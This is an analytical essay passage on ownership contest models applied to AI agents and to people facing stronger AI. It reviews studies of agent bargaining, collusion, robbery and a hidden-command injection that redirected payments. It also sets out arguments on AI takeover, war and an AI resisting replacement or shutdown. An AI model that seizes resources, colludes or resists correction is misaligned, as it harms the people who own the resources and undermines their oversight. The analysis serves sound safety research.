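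In *The Territorial Foundations of Human Property*, DeScioli and Wilson (2011) had participants control figures in a virtual world, where they could gather food items worth real money and fight over them. When the food lay in patches, whoever arrived at a patch first was more likely to win. When it was spread evenly, costly fights were rare and first arrival made no such difference. This fits the idea that people use ownership to settle disputes when fighting is costly. But the experiment varied the layout of the food, not the players' strength, so it can't show how large an advantage in strength would have overridden first arrival.

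The later experiment in *Possession is nine tenths of the law* has the same limitation. It varies the arbitrary cue that players see in a standard Hawk-Dove game, in which neither player is the better fighter.

Experiments on the paradox of power have included unequal players. Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer*, ran 24 experiments with 279 people and found support for the paradox. Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues, in *Decisiveness, peace, and inequality in games of conflict*, gave players unequal access to productive resources and compared conflicts in which the odds of winning depend on how much each player spends with conflicts in which whoever spends more always wins. These experiments test how much unequal players invest in fighting, not whether the stronger one respects a holding it could take.

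A direct test would combine the two designs. One player would hold a prize worth 10. The other could pay a fee to attack, with a 0.95 chance of winning the prize and a 0.05 chance of losing 40. If players care only about their own payoffs and the holder always resists, attacks should stop once the fee passes 7.5. If they stopped at a much lower fee, something besides the cost of fighting would be protecting the owner, such as a dislike of taking someone else's property.

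## Unequal AI agents competing for resources

AI agents sometimes compete for things only one of them can have. An AI agent here is a program in which a large language model chooses actions, such as sending messages, running code or making payments, usually for a person or company. Two agents may need the same computing time or pursue the same customer, and one may run on a far more capable model. Before applying the override threshold to these agents, we need to define x, D and V for software.

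### What fighting ability means for software

For an AI agent, x is the chance of winning a particular conflict over a particular resource, such as an attempt to take over another agent's account, outbid it for computing time or drive it out of a market. V is what the resource is worth for the agent's goal. D is what the agent loses if it tries and fails, such as money, access to a platform or permission to keep running.

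A general benchmark score doesn't measure x, because benchmarks record how often a model completes set tasks, whereas x depends on the opponent, the resource and the rules. A more capable model can be at a disadvantage if it uses a lot of energy. In *The Energy Society* (2026), a simulation in which agents use up energy and can shut down, the three smaller models gained between 1.13 and 1.42 units of energy for each unit they used under competition, while the two larger ones gained only 0.55 and 0.38. In the baseline experiment, the smaller agents stayed active for all 30 rounds, but the larger ones shut down much earlier. In a war of attrition, the larger models would have a high K, so they could lose to less capable rivals.

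Greater capability can change x, D and V separately. In the table, an agent considers taking something from an owner that will resist.

| What greater capability changes | x | V | D | Override threshold | Agent expects from attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.70 | 10 | 40 | 0.80 | −5 |
| Better odds | 0.85 | 10 | 40 | 0.80 | +2.5 |
| Smaller loss from failure | 0.70 | 10 | 20 | 0.67 | +1 |
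| More valuable prize | 0.70 | 20 | 40 | 0.67 | +2 |

D falls if a capable agent can hide its failed attempts, but rises if the agent has more accounts and permissions to lose. V may be higher for an agent that can do more with the same computing time, and lower for one that already has plenty.

An AI agent can also repeat a failed attack. An attack that works one time in 20 has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 60 independent attempts. If the attacker loses almost nothing by failing and nobody blocks it, x is close to 1 even though each attempt will probably fail. The threshold therefore has to use the chance of winning the whole conflict rather than a single attempt.

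### Where the biological assumptions fail

A failed attack doesn't injure software, because an operator can restart the agent from a saved copy. D comes mostly from outside penalties, such as a forfeited deposit or a closed account. Whoever runs a platform can therefore raise D, though this does little to deter an agent that is almost certain to win.

Developers, through training, and users, by choosing which agents to run, determine which AI agents become common, rather than natural selection. An evolutionarily stable strategy resists rare mutants, but a new model can replace a large share of all agents in a day. Weaker owners gain by resisting only while few stronger intruders attack, so a single update could end respect for ownership. Training can also preserve that respect if it teaches agents to leave other people's property alone whatever the payoffs.

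The models also treat each animal as acting for itself, whereas one operator may run thousands of copies of the same agent. Suppose a copy attacks with x = 0.95, V = 10 and D = 40, and the owner resists. The operator expects to gain 7.5 if the owner belongs to somebody else. If the owner is another of the operator's copies, the operator already holds the prize and loses 40 whichever copy wins. When copies can't recognise each other, attacking benefits the operator only if copies make up less than about 16 per cent of the owners an attacker meets.

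Unequal agents may also settle on different conventions from equal ones. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) mixed models of different capability in one population, for example eight copies each of Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, and gave each model its own label to promote. Among identical agents, chance decides which label everybody adopts. In the mixed trials the paper plots, the population adopted the largest model's label. Nothing was at stake in the choice of label, but a stronger model might also influence whether a population follows ownership or strength.

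### Bargaining over a price

Most experiments with unequal agents study bargaining. A stronger bargainer may get a better price, but the seller keeps the item unless both sides agree, so these experiments don't test whether the stronger agent respects ownership.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models bargain over real products, including cars, electronics and houses. Each model played buyer and seller against every other model and against itself, with 50 products, five buyer budgets and at most 30 rounds of offers. To measure how prices changed when a weaker model replaced DeepSeek-R1 on one side, they compared seven pairings, using 39 negotiations that ended in a deal in every pairing.

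| Weaker model | Price when it buys from DeepSeek-R1 | Price when it sells to DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2% higher | 14% lower |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2% higher | 8% lower |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1% higher | 7% lower |

Using a weak model hurt sellers more than buyers. The seller's profit must have fallen by a larger percentage than the price, because the wholesale cost stayed the same. Larger models in the Qwen2.5 family generally bargained better, but the ranking of models also depended on the measure. OpenAI's o3 moved prices in its favour the most but closed relatively few deals as a seller, while GPT-4.1 made the largest total profit.

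People using the weaker agent may not notice that they get worse deals. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let Claude models buy and sell their belongings for them, with a budget of $100 each. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes four parallel versions of this market. In two of them, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or the less capable Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. One broken folding bike sold for $65 with Opus as the seller and $38 with Haiku.

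Participants nevertheless rated the deals as about equally fair, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a seven-point scale where 4 was balanced. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for sellers' asking prices.

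An agent's role can matter as well as its ability. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), 12 of 13 models got more of the gains from a deal as sellers than as buyers, although the typical difference was small. This resembles an owner's advantage because the seller holds the item, but nobody in this setting can take the item by force.

The form of the negotiation matters too. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compares agents that exchange free-form messages with agents limited to structured offers. Buyers running on Gemini-3-Flash got 51.4 per cent of the gains with messages and 45.9 per cent without them. Some OpenAI models showed the opposite pattern, and five models showed no detectable change. A win rate from one kind of negotiation may therefore be a poor estimate of x in another.

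Agents may also ignore the stakes that the contest models depend on. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) gave buyers or sellers a good or bad alternative to a deal, along with low or high time pressure. A seller with a good alternative should hold out for more, but in one set of results the median price was $232,500 whether the seller's position was strong or weak.

Better information doesn't necessarily help agents either. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), agents correctly inferred what the other side valued but tended to concede without getting enough in return. A test of the threshold should therefore check separately whether an agent knows its odds and whether it acts on them.

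### Competing for customers and shared resources

In some markets, speed matters more than the quality of an offer. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which AI agents shopped for customers and other agents represented businesses. The shopping agents accepted the first proposal they received between 60 and 100 per cent of the time, and rarely accepted the third. GPT-4.1 was the most balanced, choosing the first proposal 60 per cent of the time and the third 13 per cent. A fast agent on a modest model could therefore beat a slower one with a better offer. Being first wins here, as it does under the ownership convention, but only because the customer's agent stops looking, not because rival businesses hold back.

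Unequal competitors can also settle into a peaceful arrangement. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), a model with 32 billion parameters and one with 14 billion set prices in the same market. They reached a stable price of about $1.78, which was above the competitive level and almost the same as the price reached by two of the larger models. The unequal pair took 458 rounds on average, compared with 195 for the equal pair. The smaller model experimented at first, then learned to follow the larger one's price.

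Such arrangements don't always hold. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a test by the company Andon Labs in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival vending machines for a simulated year. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price by email and soon undercut it. Claude Opus 5 still finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

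Agents competing for computing time can waste much of it. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes five agents that share a server with a capacity of 20 units. If each requests 8, the server is overloaded and each gets the benefit of only 2, so half the capacity is wasted. More capable agents don't necessarily avoid this. According to *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026), whether sophistication helps depends on the capacity available per agent. The paper also cites a resource game in which larger models did worse.

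An agent's power over a shared resource can come from its position rather than its model. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), some agents have authority over others that draw on the same pool. In a representative run of one version, the dominant agent took slightly more than its subordinates and the pool remained stable. In another version, with misrepresentation, the amounts agents took fluctuated and the pool became unstable. Models in that version often failed to sustain the pool even though they answered questions about the game accurately. The paper attributes these failures to the dominant agent's behaviour.

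### Taking what another agent holds

Deception can make a weaker agent hand over money without meaningfully agreeing to. Bansal and colleagues put fake credentials, scare stories and hidden commands into the descriptions of some businesses. The hidden commands often made GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B send all their payments to the dishonest business. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. The researchers wrote the deceptive text themselves, so the experiment measures how easily each model is exploited, not whether a stronger agent would choose to exploit it.

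Other simulations let agents attack or rob each other directly. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no way to find more. Staying still used 1 unit per step and moving used 2. Either agent could kill the other and take its energy.

| Model | Trials with an attack | The same, after adding "You are a player in a simulation game" |
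|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 50% | 50% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 50% | 0% |
| Five other models | 0% | 0% |

Like Grafen's desperados, these agents had almost nothing to lose, so an agent concerned only with its own survival should have attacked. Yet five of the eight models never attacked, and Claude-3.5-Haiku shared its energy in 83 per cent of trials.

Both agents had the same power to kill, so strength doesn't explain why some models attacked and others didn't. Model capability doesn't explain it well either. Masumori and Ikegami associate attacks with larger models, but GPT-4.1 and Claude-Sonnet-4 never attacked in these trials, whereas the relatively small Gemini-2.5-Flash did.

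The added sentence left the payoffs unchanged, so its apparent effect on GPT-4o suggests wording can matter as much as the stakes. But the figures appear to come from only six trials per condition. With so few trials, chance alone would produce a difference as large as GPT-4o's about 8 per cent of the time.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) also found that a single sentence of framing affected how readily agents sacrificed themselves or others. Its five agents share a fishery and can vote to move resources between members or expel one of them. Taking resources from another member therefore depends on votes, so even a highly capable agent could lose its holdings to a majority. Agents were much less inclined to expel members when the group had saved resources.

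An older simulation does give agents different strengths. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Leviathan*, gave nine agents running on GPT-3.5 equal amounts of land and food, and let them farm, trade or rob each other. If the victim resisted, the robber won with a probability that depended on the difference in strength s through the formula

x = 1/(1 + e^(−s)).

Strength averaged 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.2. An agent one standard deviation above average would beat one equally far below average only 60 per cent of the time. Reaching x = 0.8 would take a strength gap of about seven standard deviations, so the simulation provides little evidence about very unequal agents.

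At first, robberies made up an average of 39 per cent of actions across 85 runs. In the paper's example, a robber that lost a fight gained nothing and dropped one unit in social position. If failed robbers usually lost no more than that, D may have been smaller than V, which would have made an ownership convention unstable even between equals.

Robberies fell to 4 per cent of actions once every agent had submitted to a single ruler. The agents had formed a hierarchy rather than learned to respect ownership. An agent submitted by giving in to a robber, and the simulation's rules made submission permanent and prevented subordinates from refusing a superior's demands. Much of the later peace therefore follows from how Dai and colleagues designed the simulation.

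In the hunter-gatherer world of *Why Are We Moral?* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025), robbery also depends on relative physical ability. The victim of a failed robbery can choose whether to strike back, so D depends on that choice. Agents instructed to be selfish survived to the end in 4 of 20 runs, compared with 12 for agents instructed to care about everyone. When food was scarce, selfish agents sometimes killed each other because they saw each other as threats. The researchers varied scarcity, communication and whether agents could see each other's moral type, but not strength or ownership.

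Researchers have also studied possession with reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error which actions bring reward. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017), agents of equal ability gathered apples and could tag rivals to keep them away. On maps with walled areas, the first agent to learn to keep others out took most of the reward for a long time, and on one map the others never caught up. On maps that were harder to defend, learning first gave no such advantage. The early learner kept its territory by force, though an observer could easily mistake its success for a sign that rivals respected its ownership.

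The agents in *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) learned to stop their usual trading partner from cheating them but defended themselves less consistently against a third party. An agent that protects its holdings well against familiar rivals may therefore be an easy target for a newcomer.

### An experiment that would test the threshold

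None of these studies varies ownership and strength independently in a setting where one agent can take what another holds. Zhu and colleagues test each model as both buyer and seller, but a buyer can't seize the item. Dai and colleagues allow robbery between agents of different strengths, but every agent starts with the same holdings and can be either robber or victim.

A suitable experiment could use a block of computing time worth 10 points. One coin toss would decide which of two agents holds the block, and a second would decide which is stronger. Holding the block would give no advantage in a fight. A lottery would decide each fight, giving the stronger agent a known probability x of winning, so x would not have to be inferred from a benchmark. The loser would be charged D points.

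In the first stage, a scripted owner would always resist, and the intruder would know this. The threshold then gives an exact prediction for an intruder that tries to maximise its points. The table shows what a stronger intruder expects from attacking.

| x | D = 40 (threshold 0.8) | D = 15 (threshold 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | −12.5 | −1.25 |
| 0.70 | −5 | +2.5 |
| 0.90 | +5 | +7.5 |

At x = 0.7, such an intruder should leave when D is 40 and attack when D is 15. An agent that respects ownership regardless of payoffs would leave in both cases, and one that follows only strength would attack in both. Researchers could also replace the word "owner" with an arbitrary label such as "blue". If agents then attack more often, they had been holding back because of the idea of property, not the payoffs.

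The second stage would test whether a convention can last. Many agents would meet in random pairs, swap roles between meetings and choose without seeing the other's move. Some groups would start with agents that respect ownership and others with agents that follow strength. If agents adapt to their payoffs, both rules could persist below the threshold, but only the strength rule should persist above it. The simulation software that Hall and colleagues provide with their model could help generate separate predictions for cases where the same two agents meet repeatedly.

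A later version could replace the lottery with a real contest, such as a race to solve programming problems. Researchers would first measure how often each model wins when nobody owns the prize, then ask the agents to estimate their odds before they choose whether to attack. These estimates would be useful because an agent that attacks at x = 0.7 and D = 40 may be overestimating its chances rather than ignoring the threshold.

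This would take far more than six trials per condition, because reliably detecting a rise in attacks from 50 to 60 per cent requires about 390 independent trials per condition. In the second stage, agents in the same group influence each other, so researchers would have to count each group, not each encounter, as one observation.

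## People as the weaker owners

People own nearly all the world's land, buildings, companies and computers, and under current law AI systems own nothing. If AI systems surpass people in the abilities that decide conflicts, people will be owners facing much stronger intruders.

The contest models predict little protection for people who own something a stronger AI system wants. A widening gap in fighting ability pushes the AI system's chance of winning, x, towards 1 and may also shrink its loss from a failed attempt, D. Suppose the prize is worth 10, x is 0.99 and D is only 1. The override threshold is then about 0.09, far below x, and the AI system can expect to gain 9.89 by attacking even if the owners fight back. The owners would do better to give way, so the ownership convention alone no longer protects them.

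Even an intruder that is sure to win the fight can be stopped by a guaranteed loss from taking the property or by punishment from third parties. Much of the debate about AI and property is therefore about whether people would have such protection and where it would come from.

### Law that AI systems need among themselves

The economist Robin Hanson thinks protection for people's property could come from the AI systems' dealings with each other. *Prefer Law to Values* (Hanson, 2009) argues that people should worry more about sharing a law with future robots than about sharing values with them. Hanson compares living among vastly more capable robots to retiring abroad. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they look for a country with low prices where the locals will respect their property. If robots keep the peace with people under the law they use among themselves, people could live comfortably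 on what they own in a much richer economy.

The argument assumes many robots, none of which can safely ignore the rest. Between two equally strong robots, x is 0.5 and D may be large, so respect for ownership can be stable. People then benefit from a rule they couldn't enforce themselves. But Hanson's conclusion depends on robots applying the same law to people, and the comparison with retirement doesn't explain why robots would.

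*Might law save us from uncaring AI?*, a reply to Hanson, begins with the obvious objection that a sufficiently powerful AI system would seem to gain by taking property whenever the property's value, minus the cost of stealing it, exceeds what the owner could produce with it. Its author had expected law to protect people only while AI was about as weak as they are, but came to find Hanson's view somewhat more plausible.

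In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues that AI systems have a reason to respect people's property. He describes secure property as a focal point, meaning an outcome that everyone settles on because they expect everyone else to. Taking property from people would weaken that expectation and so endanger what the AI systems own. In an AXRP interview, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he adds that this holds even if people do no useful work. They could be "pure rentiers", living entirely on income from their property, and expropriating them might still disrupt the capital markets that AI systems use.

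The more people own, the less this protects them. Suppose an AI system holds property worth 200, and its share of a seizure from people would be worth 10. It loses on average if the seizure raises the chance of losing its own property by more than 5 percentage points. If its share would be worth 100, the increase has to exceed 50 points before it loses on average. This protection is therefore weakest at the start, when people own nearly everything and AI systems have little to lose.

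People could also lose their property without anyone breaking the law. A reader's comment on *Give AIs a stake in the future* points out that groups which lose all their economic power rarely keep their political power, citing the European aristocracy as an example. A government that no longer depended on people's work might tax their wealth heavily while leaving AI systems' property alone, which would alarm those systems less than open theft would.

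### Whether AI systems could leave people out

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, reject the idea that AI systems' need for law would protect people. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they first question whether there would be many comparable AI systems. One might dominate the rest, or several might build a single successor to pursue their combined goals.

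Even if there were many AI systems, they could respect each other's property and ignore people's. People don't expect a farmer who takes eggs from a hen to steal from the neighbours. Yudkowsky and Soares add that AI systems might be able to check whether they can trust each other by directly inspecting each other's minds. People couldn't take part in this. Other AI systems would then learn nothing new when one of them seized people's property, and the 5-point increase in risk from the earlier example might not occur.

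They also imagine a city whose laws give most of the property and all the big decisions to mice. Nobody could predict exactly how the arrangement would end, but the humans living there would surely take control.

An ownership rule that protects AI owners but not people could be stable in the contest models, because each kind of encounter can have its own outcome. AI systems could respect ownership when the owner is another AI system and let strength decide when the owner is a person. Stability alone is therefore no reason to expect a rule that protects everyone.

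However, a rule that leaves out the weakest owners could be dangerous for AI systems too. Once AI systems have taken everything from people, the weakest among them could be next. The strongest could also be at risk later if newer systems overtake them. Like a young animal that defers to its elders, an AI system that expects to fall behind can gain from a rule that protects weak owners.

Hanson makes a related proposal in *Chalmers Reply #2*, a response to the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers describes an ideal in which people could prove that AI systems, and all the systems they build, will keep certain benign values. Hanson thinks it would be easier and safer to enforce contracts in which older generations pay younger ones to preserve specific loyalties. A reader objected that property is only a social convention, so the payments would be meaningless unless the younger generation kept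 respecting it.

AI systems have less reason to fear being next if they can agree on a clear boundary. The difference between people and AI systems is easy to see, while a line between stronger and weaker AI systems would be harder to draw and might keep moving. A single dominant system would have nobody to fear. Hanson's and Assadi's case is therefore most convincing if there are many AI systems, none is sure of staying ahead, and they can't fully verify each other's intentions.

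### What a stronger party gains from trade

A stronger party may also leave people alone because it wants something from them. Sceptics answer that people don't trade with ants, but Katja Grace argues in *We Don't Trade With Ants* (2023) that the real obstacle to such trade is that people can't communicate with ants.

Ants could do useful work, such as cleaning inside pipes or carrying adhesive to cracks that people can't reach. Grace estimates that a million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 in sugar. She thinks $5 might be enough to hire them. For that money they could perhaps clean the floor of a small cafeteria, while a human cleaner costs about $35 an hour. Nobody can get this work by force, since killing the ants yields only dirt and a few crumbs.

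AI systems can talk to people, so this obstacle to trade wouldn't exist. Even somebody with no useful skills could agree to move out of the way, which would save the stronger party the trouble of removing them. Grace concedes, though, that ants can do things people can't, while AI systems may eventually do everything people can. People might then be less useful to AI systems than talking ants would be to people.

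Her argument applies better to people's labour than to their property. A power station still works after somebody seizes it, and the new owner can offer its staff their old jobs. Trade protects the owner only if seizing the property would end cooperation that the taker values.

An AI system might also pay people very little to move. Suppose they live on land worth 10 to the system, which could remove them by force at a cost of 2. It would pay them at most 2 to leave. Both sides would do better than in a fight, but the owners would still lose most of the land's value.

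### Trade as a reason not to attack

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose making trade between people and AI systems valuable enough to prevent a conflict. They consider AI systems that have goals that conflict with people's, can reason strategically, and are strong enough to have some chance of winning, but not without risk.

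Under current law, such an AI system belongs to the company that made it. If its goals overlap with the company's by only 40 per cent, the company has good reason to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80 per cent. Being replaced would stop the system from pursuing its goals, so it has reason to resist. If it did, the government would probably help the company. Salib and Goldstein represent the conflict with these payoffs, with the AI system's listed first.

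| AI system's choice | People attack | People ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| Ignore people | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

People can attack an AI system by shutting it down, retraining it or taking total control of it. Each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, yet both would be better off at peace, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. It is harsher than a Hawk-Dove game in which D exceeds V, where a contestant facing a Hawk does better to retreat. Here a side that doesn't fight back loses everything, so no ownership convention can be stable.

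Threatening the AI system with punishment doesn't deter it if it already expects people to shut it down, because, like Grafen's desperados, it has nothing left to lose.

Giving an AI system a right not to be deleted might help, but only in some cases. In Salib and Goldstein's example, this right raises the system's payoff from obeying people who exploit it to 1,500 and leaves people with 3,500, so both sides do better to keep to the arrangement. But if a successful surprise attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the arrangement can't work. The system needs more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile, which leaves people with less than the 3,000 they would get by ignoring the system. People also couldn't credibly promise to honour the right for ever.

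Salib and Goldstein therefore propose that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. For example, an AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing time. Courts could enforce a small bargain like this, but they couldn't enforce a promise not to overthrow humanity, because there would be no courts after a successful overthrow.

In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could get from a surprise attack. Three assumptions make this result look more secure than it is.

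Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, and say that including it would generally just require more trades. This is true only if the discount is tiny. If each trade counts for a fraction δ of the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only when δ is above 0.9994. With a 0.1 per cent chance that trading ends after each exchange, the series is worth only 3,000. Frequent trade can make up for discounting. If both sides discount the future by 5 per cent a year, about 84 trades a year are enough. The result depends on how much the two sides gain from trade each year compared with the value of the prize.

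The model also gives an attacker a total of 5,000 no matter when it attacks, so a side that attacks after 1,000 trades loses the 3,000 it has already earned. A real attacker could keep those earnings and even spend them on weapons. If attackers keep their earnings, peace lasts only while each side expects future trade to be worth more than an attack.

Finally, peace requires each side to trust the other. Even when peace is worth more than 5,000, a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too. The table shows how strongly a side in the model can suspect an attack before attacking becomes its better choice.

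| Trades each side expects | Value of peace | Peace is better if the chance of being attacked is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1,700 | 5,100 | 9% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 3,000 | 9,000 | 80% |
| 10,000 | 30,000 | 96% |

If the number of trades is only just above 1,667, a slight suspicion is enough to cause a war. Salib and Goldstein recognise that mutual attack remains stable, and suggest that people grant rights early to show they intend to cooperate.

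All this requires people to have something to sell, and Salib and Goldstein think people may have it even if AI systems become better at every task. They give the example of a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. That would cost her $500 in lost work, so she hires a slower accountant for $300. The accountant has a comparative advantage in doing taxes. Similarly, an AI system short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers so that it can use its chips for something more valuable.

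The argument fails if the AI system is short of something that people also need. If energy is scarce, for example, the system would gain by seizing the power supply and letting people die, because it could use the energy that keeps them alive more efficiently itself.

Salib and Goldstein also concede that their proposal can't restrain an AI system that could win while losing almost nothing and needs nothing from people. As x approaches 1 and the losses from conflict shrink, peace depends more and more on trade. Trade could even help a system become that powerful by making it rich.

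To prevent this, they would forbid AI systems from improving their own capabilities without human oversight and from investing in weapons or political influence. They also suggest a mechanism to cripple production of advanced AI chips in an emergency. Even if people couldn't prevent an AI victory, they could then make it less valuable, as an owner might burn a crop before a thief can take it.

### When the balance of power is shifting

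So far, each side's chance of winning has stayed fixed. Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, considers what happens when AI systems grow stronger over time. He uses a model of war that the political scientist James Fearon set out in 1995 and Robert Powell and others later developed.

In this model, two sides can fight over a prize or agree to divide it. Suppose the prize is worth 100, a war would destroy 20 of it, and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side expects 40 from a war, so both prefer any division that gives each more than 40.

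War can still happen if the two sides disagree about the odds. If each believes it has a 65 per cent chance of winning, each expects 52 from fighting, and no division of 100 can satisfy both. Goldstein thinks this kind of disagreement is especially likely between people and AI systems. The two have never fought a war, and nobody knows how to turn a benchmark score into a chance of victory.

A shift in power can cause a war even when both sides agree on the odds. Suppose people and an AI system have 100 to divide this year and another 100 next year. People have a 0.9 chance of winning a war this year, but only a 0.1 chance if they wait until next year. A war destroys a fifth of the resources in that year and every later year, and the winner keeps the rest. People therefore expect 0.9 × 160 = 144 from attacking now, and the AI system expects 16.

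Both sides would prefer a deal that gives people 80 and the AI system 20 each year, for totals of 160 and 40. But next year the AI system could expect 0.9 × 80 = 72 from a war, so it would no longer accept 20. It can promise this year to accept 20 next year, but nothing will hold it to that promise once it is stronger.

The AI system could try to make up for this by giving people all 100 this year. The table shows whether that would be enough. People's share next year is at least what they could expect from a war, and at most what is left after the AI system gets what it could expect from one.

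| People's chance of winning next year | People's share next year | People's total over both years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 72 to 92 | 172 to 192 |
| 0.7 | 56 to 76 | 156 to 176 |
| 0.5 | 40 to 60 | 140 to 160 |
| 0.3 | 24 to 44 | 124 to 144 |
| 0.1 | 8 to 28 | 108 to 128 |

If people's chance of winning falls only to 0.7, they do better to wait, because every bargain gives them more than the 144 they expect from attacking now. If it falls to 0.5, whether they should wait depends on how well they can bargain next year. If it falls to 0.1, they get at most 128 by waiting, so they attack even though the war destroys resources that both sides could have used. An AI system that foresees this may try to attack first.

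States have sometimes acted on this logic. Goldstein cites Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to stop Iraq from gaining nuclear weapons and shifting the balance of power.

According to Goldstein, Fearon argued in 1996 that bargaining may reliably prevent war if power shifts gradually. AI progress might not be gradual, since new abilities sometimes appear suddenly and AI systems may speed up their own development. Goldstein therefore recommends capping increases in AI capabilities. In the example, a cap that kept people's chance of winning at 0.7 would remove their reason to attack.

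Some possible bargains would change the two sides' relative strength. An AI system that accepted an off-switch would be weaker in every later dispute, and people would be weaker if they let the system improve itself. Either side may therefore refuse a concession that looks minor today.

People could lose their property even without a war. If their chance of winning one falls slowly, they may never have a good moment to attack, but their share of each new bargain can keep shrinking until they have very little.

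### Whether an AI system would want the prize

All these arguments depend on the AI system valuing what people own. Its aims come from training, and if training produces a system with no use for people's property, V is zero and it has no reason to attack, even if it is certain to win.

One reader objected to Hanson that if people can build robots to obey the law, they don't need to rely on the robots' self-interest. Salib and Goldstein cite a similar legal proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues to train AI systems to be motivated to follow the law. A commenter in a debate about *On Owning Galaxies* likewise suggested that future AI systems may follow their developer's specification in the spirit the developer intended.

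Goldstein replies that developers can't simply give a system its goals. The system learns them indirectly, from rewards that may not match what the developer wanted. It may also learn a goal that produces good behaviour in training but different behaviour in a new situation.

An AI system can seek resources even if no one trained it to value property, because money, computing power and freedom from interference help with almost any goal. This is known as instrumental convergence. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI system whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. It would have no use for a house, but it could always use more chips and electricity.

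This makes it plausible that V is above zero, but it doesn't follow that the system would attack. Training may also have given it an aversion to taking other people's property, which would count against attacking whether it won or lost. If that aversion is worth 50 to the system and it is sure to win, it won't attack for a prize worth 10 but will for one worth 1,000. If training has instead taught it never to take property, the size of the prize doesn't matter. It is hard to tell these two kinds of restraint apart in experiments with small prizes, so good behaviour in them is weak evidence of what a system would do if it could take nearly everything.

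An obedient AI system may also endanger people other than the one it obeys. If it does whatever its owner asks, its owner can use it to take what others hold. Those people then face a much stronger intruder, even though the AI system isn't trying to gain anything for itself. Training it to put the law above its owner's orders would reduce this danger, provided its owner can't retrain it or change the law.
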